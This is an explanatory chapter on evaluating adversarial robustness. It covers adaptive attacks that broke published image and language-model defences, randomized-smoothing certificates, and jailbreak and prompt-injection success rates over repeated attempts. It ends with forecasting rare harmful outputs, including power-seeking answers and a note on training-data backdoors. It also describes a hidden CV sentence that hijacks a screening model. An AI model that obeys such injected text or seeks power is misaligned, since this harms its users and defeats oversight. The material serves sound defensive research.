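Random tests don't measure robust risk, so researchers have to attack a model to measure it. If an attack finds nothing, the model may be robust, or the attack may have missed inputs that would fool it. High accuracy on ordinary inputs doesn't show that a model is robust either. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an attacker can often reduce a system with better-than-human accuracy to the level of random guessing.

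### What a failed attack proves

As with PGD, the mistakes any attack finds are real, so they give a lower limit on robust error. Suppose a classifier gets 95 of 100 test images right, and two attacks each fool it on 30 of those 95, with 10 images in common. Including the 5 ordinary mistakes, the error measured with either attack alone is 35%. But an attacker can use whichever attack works on a given image. Together, the two fool the classifier on 50 images, so its robust error on this sample is at least 55%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends counting this way, with the strongest attack for each image.

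We know only that two attacks failed on the other 45 images. An upper limit on the robust error requires a proof. If someone proves that no allowed change can alter the answer on 35 of these images, the robust error is at most 65%, and the remaining 10 are unresolved.

Athalye and his co-authors point out that a critic can refute a defence with one successful attack, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Most published defences come without a proof. Their designers instead list attacks that failed, and the strength of that evidence depends on how hard they tried to break their own work. Critics therefore ask for an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the particular defence, in the spirit of Kerckhoffs's principle.

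### Nine defences, then thirteen

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined defences accepted for 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They chose the nine that were presented as able to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, but without a proof. Seven of the nine made the model's gradients useless to an attacker, in some cases by accident. A gradient attack on such a model stops early, as Biggio and colleagues' search did on a very confident network, even though the misclassified images still exist. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, six of the seven defences failed completely and one failed partly.

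The claims of the other two defenses held. Both relied on adversarial training, and one was Mądry and colleagues' method. The other's claim held partly because it was modest, at about 16% accuracy against changes half as large as the usual limit.

One of the broken defences recoded the pixel values before passing them to an adversarially trained network. Its designers had measured 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but the adapted attack reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training without the recoding keeps nearly 50% at the same limit. The recoding had therefore weakened the network, which had been trained on the output of an attack that could not find its worst inputs.

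The designers of another defence had considered a stronger attack but dismissed it as computationally impossible. The strongest attack they tried left the model with 32.8% accuracy, and the adapted attack reduced that to 0%. Athalye and colleagues argue that evaluators should not artificially limit the attacker's computing time, because a model is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

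They also list signs that an attack is failing because it is flawed rather than because the model is robust. An attacker with no limit on the changes can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, so an unlimited attack that doesn't succeed every time has a fault. An attacker who sees the whole model can do everything an outsider can, so an outsider should never do better. A much larger limit should produce clearly more successes, because the larger set of allowed changes contains the smaller one. A designer can run these checks in an afternoon, though passing them doesn't prove that the attack is strong.

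Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of new defences whose designers had tried an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They selected thirteen defences from three leading conferences and got past all of them without new techniques. Most of the defended models were no more robust than an undefended one. The designers had often reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence, without asking whether it suited their own.

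Tramèr and colleagues chose each of the thirteen defences to illustrate a different idea, so breaking all thirteen doesn't establish a failure rate for the whole field. They did report on every defence they selected, leaving out none that survived. The result is mainly evidence about testing. A designer who knows exactly how his defence works can attack it in good faith and still badly overestimate its strength. Critics have a stronger motive to break it than a designer who wants to publish it.

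Tramèr and colleagues found that no single attack strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. This is a problem for leaderboards, which need the same test for every entry. For example, RobustBench's standard attack overestimated the robustness of the MeanSparse defense.

### A proof for one kind of change

Some methods can check every allowed change to an input exactly, but in 2019 none worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values, and recognising ImageNet photographs takes far larger networks. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) avoid this limit by building a new classifier from the network and proving the new classifier's robustness instead.

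To classify an image, the smoothed classifier makes many copies of it and adds random normal noise with standard deviation s to every colour value. It asks the network about each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Let pA be a lower bound on the probability of the most common class, and pB an upper bound on the probability of any other class. Then no change to the image smaller than

radius = (s/2) × (Q(pA) − Q(pB))

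can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Q is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Q(0.99) is 2.33, because a normal variable falls below 2.33 standard deviations 99% of the time. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, which run from 0 to 1. With s = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

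Suppose there are two classes and the network calls 99% of the noisy copies "cat". We know nothing else about the network, so we have to assume its answers are arranged in the way that helps the attacker most. Cohen and colleagues prove that this arrangement is a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, with "cat" on one side. For 99% of the copies to fall on the cat side, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations from the image, which is a distance of 1.16 when the standard deviation is 0.5. If the attacker moves the image half of this distance, 88% of the copies still fall on the cat side, and "cat" keeps its majority until the image reaches the boundary.

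The proof makes no assumption about the network, so it applies to networks of any size or design. The radius is also the largest that can be proved from the two probabilities alone, because for any larger change, some network with the same probabilities would give a different answer.

Cohen and colleagues measured the following accuracies on ImageNet, choosing the best of several noise levels for each radius. "Certified" means that the answer was right and no change within the radius could alter it.

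| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger radii but makes the photographs harder to recognise, so the designer again pays for robustness with ordinary accuracy.

The certificate covers only changes within its radius, which is small. If an attacker shifts all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels out of 255, the change has size 1.74, which is outside a radius of 1.16. Spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of 1.16 is less than one level per value. Cropping or rotating a picture usually changes it by far more than that.

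The guarantee is also statistical. Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph and left a chance of up to 0.1% that the stated radius was too large. The number of copies also limits the radius. With s at 0.5, the largest radius that 100,000 copies can establish is about 1.9, even if the network gives the same answer for all of them. Ten times as many copies raise this limit only to about 2.2.

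In everyday use, the classifier would use far fewer copies and abstain when the vote is close. An attacker can make it abstain frequently with changes slightly smaller than the radius. These abstentions might be harmless in a photo album, but not in a car.

Finally, certified accuracy is still an average over test images. At radius 0.5, 51% of the images are misclassified or have no certificate. An attacker who can choose the starting image can reuse one of the classifier's mistakes, as in the test set attack.

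### Language models have no allowed set

Most attacks on language models are jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the model acts against its user.

For photographs, researchers restricted the allowed set to images close to the original, because replacing a cat with a dog changes the right answer. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that this reason for a limit does not apply to jailbreaks. Instructions for making a weapon are forbidden whatever the user typed, so researchers nearly always let the attacker send any text.

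If A(x) contains every possible text for every x, robust risk becomes the worst-case error over all inputs. As with the spam filter, a single mistake then raises it to 100%, so it can't distinguish a good model from a bad one. Evaluators therefore report how often specific attackers succeed in a given number of attempts. This rate depends on the attackers as much as on the model.

Rando and colleagues think the problems have also become harder to define and evaluate. A misclassified photograph is plainly an error, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and people without specialist knowledge struggle to tell whether dangerous instructions would work. Researchers often leave the decision to another language model. Some of these automatic judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if its content is harmless. A defence that filters answers in much the same way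 as the judge can get a nearly perfect score while still letting through harmful answers that the judge misses. Evaluators also have to measure how useful a model remains across an open-ended range of tasks, because a model that refuses everything is perfectly safe.

A successful prompt injection is easier to recognise, because a test can check whether the model sent an email it shouldn't have. But the attacker can still write anything. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so another team may be unable to repeat a published test.

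Rando and colleagues consider several replies to their pessimism. One is that researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones, which are harder. Another is that newer models resist attacks better than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true in general, but they think worst-case security has barely improved. They would like more work on small, well-defined problems, such as attacks of a fixed length, where researchers could measure progress as they did with pixel limits. Gilmer and colleagues' complaint about pixel limits would apply here too, since no real attacker has to keep to a fixed length.

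Defences for language models have since failed in the same way as the earlier image defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but they had usually tried only a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose search not adapted to the defence. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, and none of the defences was robust. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the leading developers know that passing a static test is weak evidence of robustness.

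People did especially well. Nasr and colleagues held an online contest with over 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. With image classifiers, by contrast, a simple gradient search finds pixel changes that cause errors far better than any person can. Text consists of separate words, so an attacker can't change it in tiny steps, and gradient searches on it are still unreliable. Security engineers are used to people outperforming programs, since people find most new attacks on computer systems. But relying on people makes evaluation expensive, and the result depends on who takes part.

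The tests differed between defences, so the 12 success rates cannot be used to rank them. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers large amounts of computing power, to learn whether a defence could be broken rather than how much effort breaking it would take. A defence that fails this test may still deter a casual attacker.

### Instructions and data

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that anyone will fully solve prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, compares prompt injection with an older attack on websites. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form that asks for, say, a name, and a badly written site runs the command. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the name to the database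 separately, so the database never treats a name as a command.

A language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next, whether a sentence came from its user or from a stranger's web page. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to judge a CV in which the candidate has hidden a sentence telling the model to approve him. Developers can train a model to ignore such sentences, or they can mark which parts of the text are data. David C considers these measures useful because they make attacks less likely, but he warns against any product that claims to stop them.

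His advice is to limit what a deceived model can do. If a model reads email from strangers, it should have no more privileges than a stranger would, and ordinary software should enforce this. A designer should assume that an attacker may gain control of every tool the model can use. If that would be intolerable, the task may not suit a language model. This approach puts an upper limit on what the model can do when deceived, though nobody can prove an upper limit on how often an attacker will deceive it. For example, an engineer can prevent the model from ever sending a payment by denying it access to the payment system.

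David C also recommends logging failed actions, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get an injection right.

### One attempt and a hundred

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. A developer could truthfully report that the model resists 99% of attacks, even though an attacker who spent an afternoon trying would probably get through.

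Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published success rates for repeated attack attempts in its system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its tests. The table compares some of the prompt injection rates with the values the formula gives.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% (10 attempts) | 38% |
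| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% (100 attempts) | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% (200 attempts) | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, indirect injection | 0.5% | 5.5% (15 attempts) | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, indirect injection | 0.2% | 2.0% (15 attempts) | 3.0% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. The rest come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), which quotes results from July 2026.

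In every row, the measured rate is below the rate calculated for independent attempts, most likely because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an attempt succeeds 2% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the rest. The average is 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only 43% of scenarios, instead of the 63% expected if every scenario had a 1% rate. The single-attempt average therefore doesn't determine the success rate after many attempts, so developers have to measure both. An attacker who learns from each failure could also succeed more often than the formula implies.

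By these figures, the newer models are much harder to hijack. Opus 5 had the lowest rate of any model in its comparison. The best model from another company, Meta's Muse Spark, was hijacked within 15 attempts in 16.5% of cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. The rate after 15 attempts fell along with the rate after one, which is evidence that more than the average case has improved. But the tests of Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 may have used different attacks, so the table doesn't necessarily show a single trend.

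The measured success rate of an attack depends heavily on the test. In the indirect injection test, 0.5% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded. VentureBeat reports that when an adaptive attacker targeted the same model in a coding environment, 7.03% of single attempts succeeded, or 2.09% with extra safeguards. The task differed as well as the attacker, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from adaptation. The results for Opus 4.6 also varied with the task. With safeguards on, attackers who targeted it while it operated a screen succeeded 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt, but in a restricted coding environment none of 200 attempts succeeded.

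In a recent test described in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. If the scenarios are a random sample of those that matter and real attackers are no better than the testers, the rule of three puts the true success rate below about 2.3% with 95% confidence. That is reassuring for a user who visits a few doubtful web pages, but less so when an attacker can put a page in front of a million agents. At a success rate of one in 10,000, far too low for 129 scenarios to detect, the attacker could expect to hijack about 100 of them.

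### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Rare failures matter even without a determined attacker, because a popular model answers billions of queries. Suppose a developer tests a model on 900 queries and sees no forbidden answer. The same rule puts an upper bound of about 0.33% on the failure rate, which still allows about 300 failures in 90,000 queries.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal a thousand times and a forbidden answer once. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the forbidden answer. This can be one in a million for one query and one in a thousand for another, but a tester who asks each once will most likely see two refusals.

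If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one forbidden answer is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

For 100,000 queries that each have a probability of one in 100,000, this is again 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

The forecast relies on a regularity in the highest probabilities. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% each work with a probability of at least 10^−8, and the single most dangerous works with a probability of 10^−4. The exponent halves when the group shrinks to a tenth of its size. If this pattern continues, the most dangerous of 10,000 queries will work with a probability of about 10^−2, and the most dangerous of 100,000 with a probability of about 10^−1. The factor isn't always a half, so Jones and colleagues estimate it by fitting a line to the ten highest values after taking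 logarithms twice. They justify the line by extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

They tested this on requests for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another language model wrote up to 100,000 queries for each substance, so they could check their forecasts against actual results. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% then covers anything from 0.1% to 10%. But forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, and only 34% of theirs were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal curve to all the queries.

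The method also worked for failures that no user intends. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions, like those a business might give its assistant, and measured how likely each was to make a model choose a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points. They acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does when it acts freely.

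All of these forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and add that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. The method extends the i.i.d. guarantee to much rarer events, so it predicts what will happen when many people try the kinds of query the developer has already collected, but not the effect of a kind that nobody has tried. It would also miss a backdoor from poisoned training data, because the trigger practically never occurs in ordinary use.

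The alternative is to search for the worst query directly, as an adaptive attacker would. Jones and colleagues note that such a search may find a query so strange that nobody would send it, or look in the wrong place and miss one that somebody will send. They suggest also running the forecast on live traffic, so that it picks up new kinds of query as they arrive. This would warn a developer about a method that was spreading among users, but the warning would come too late for an attack that needs to succeed only once.
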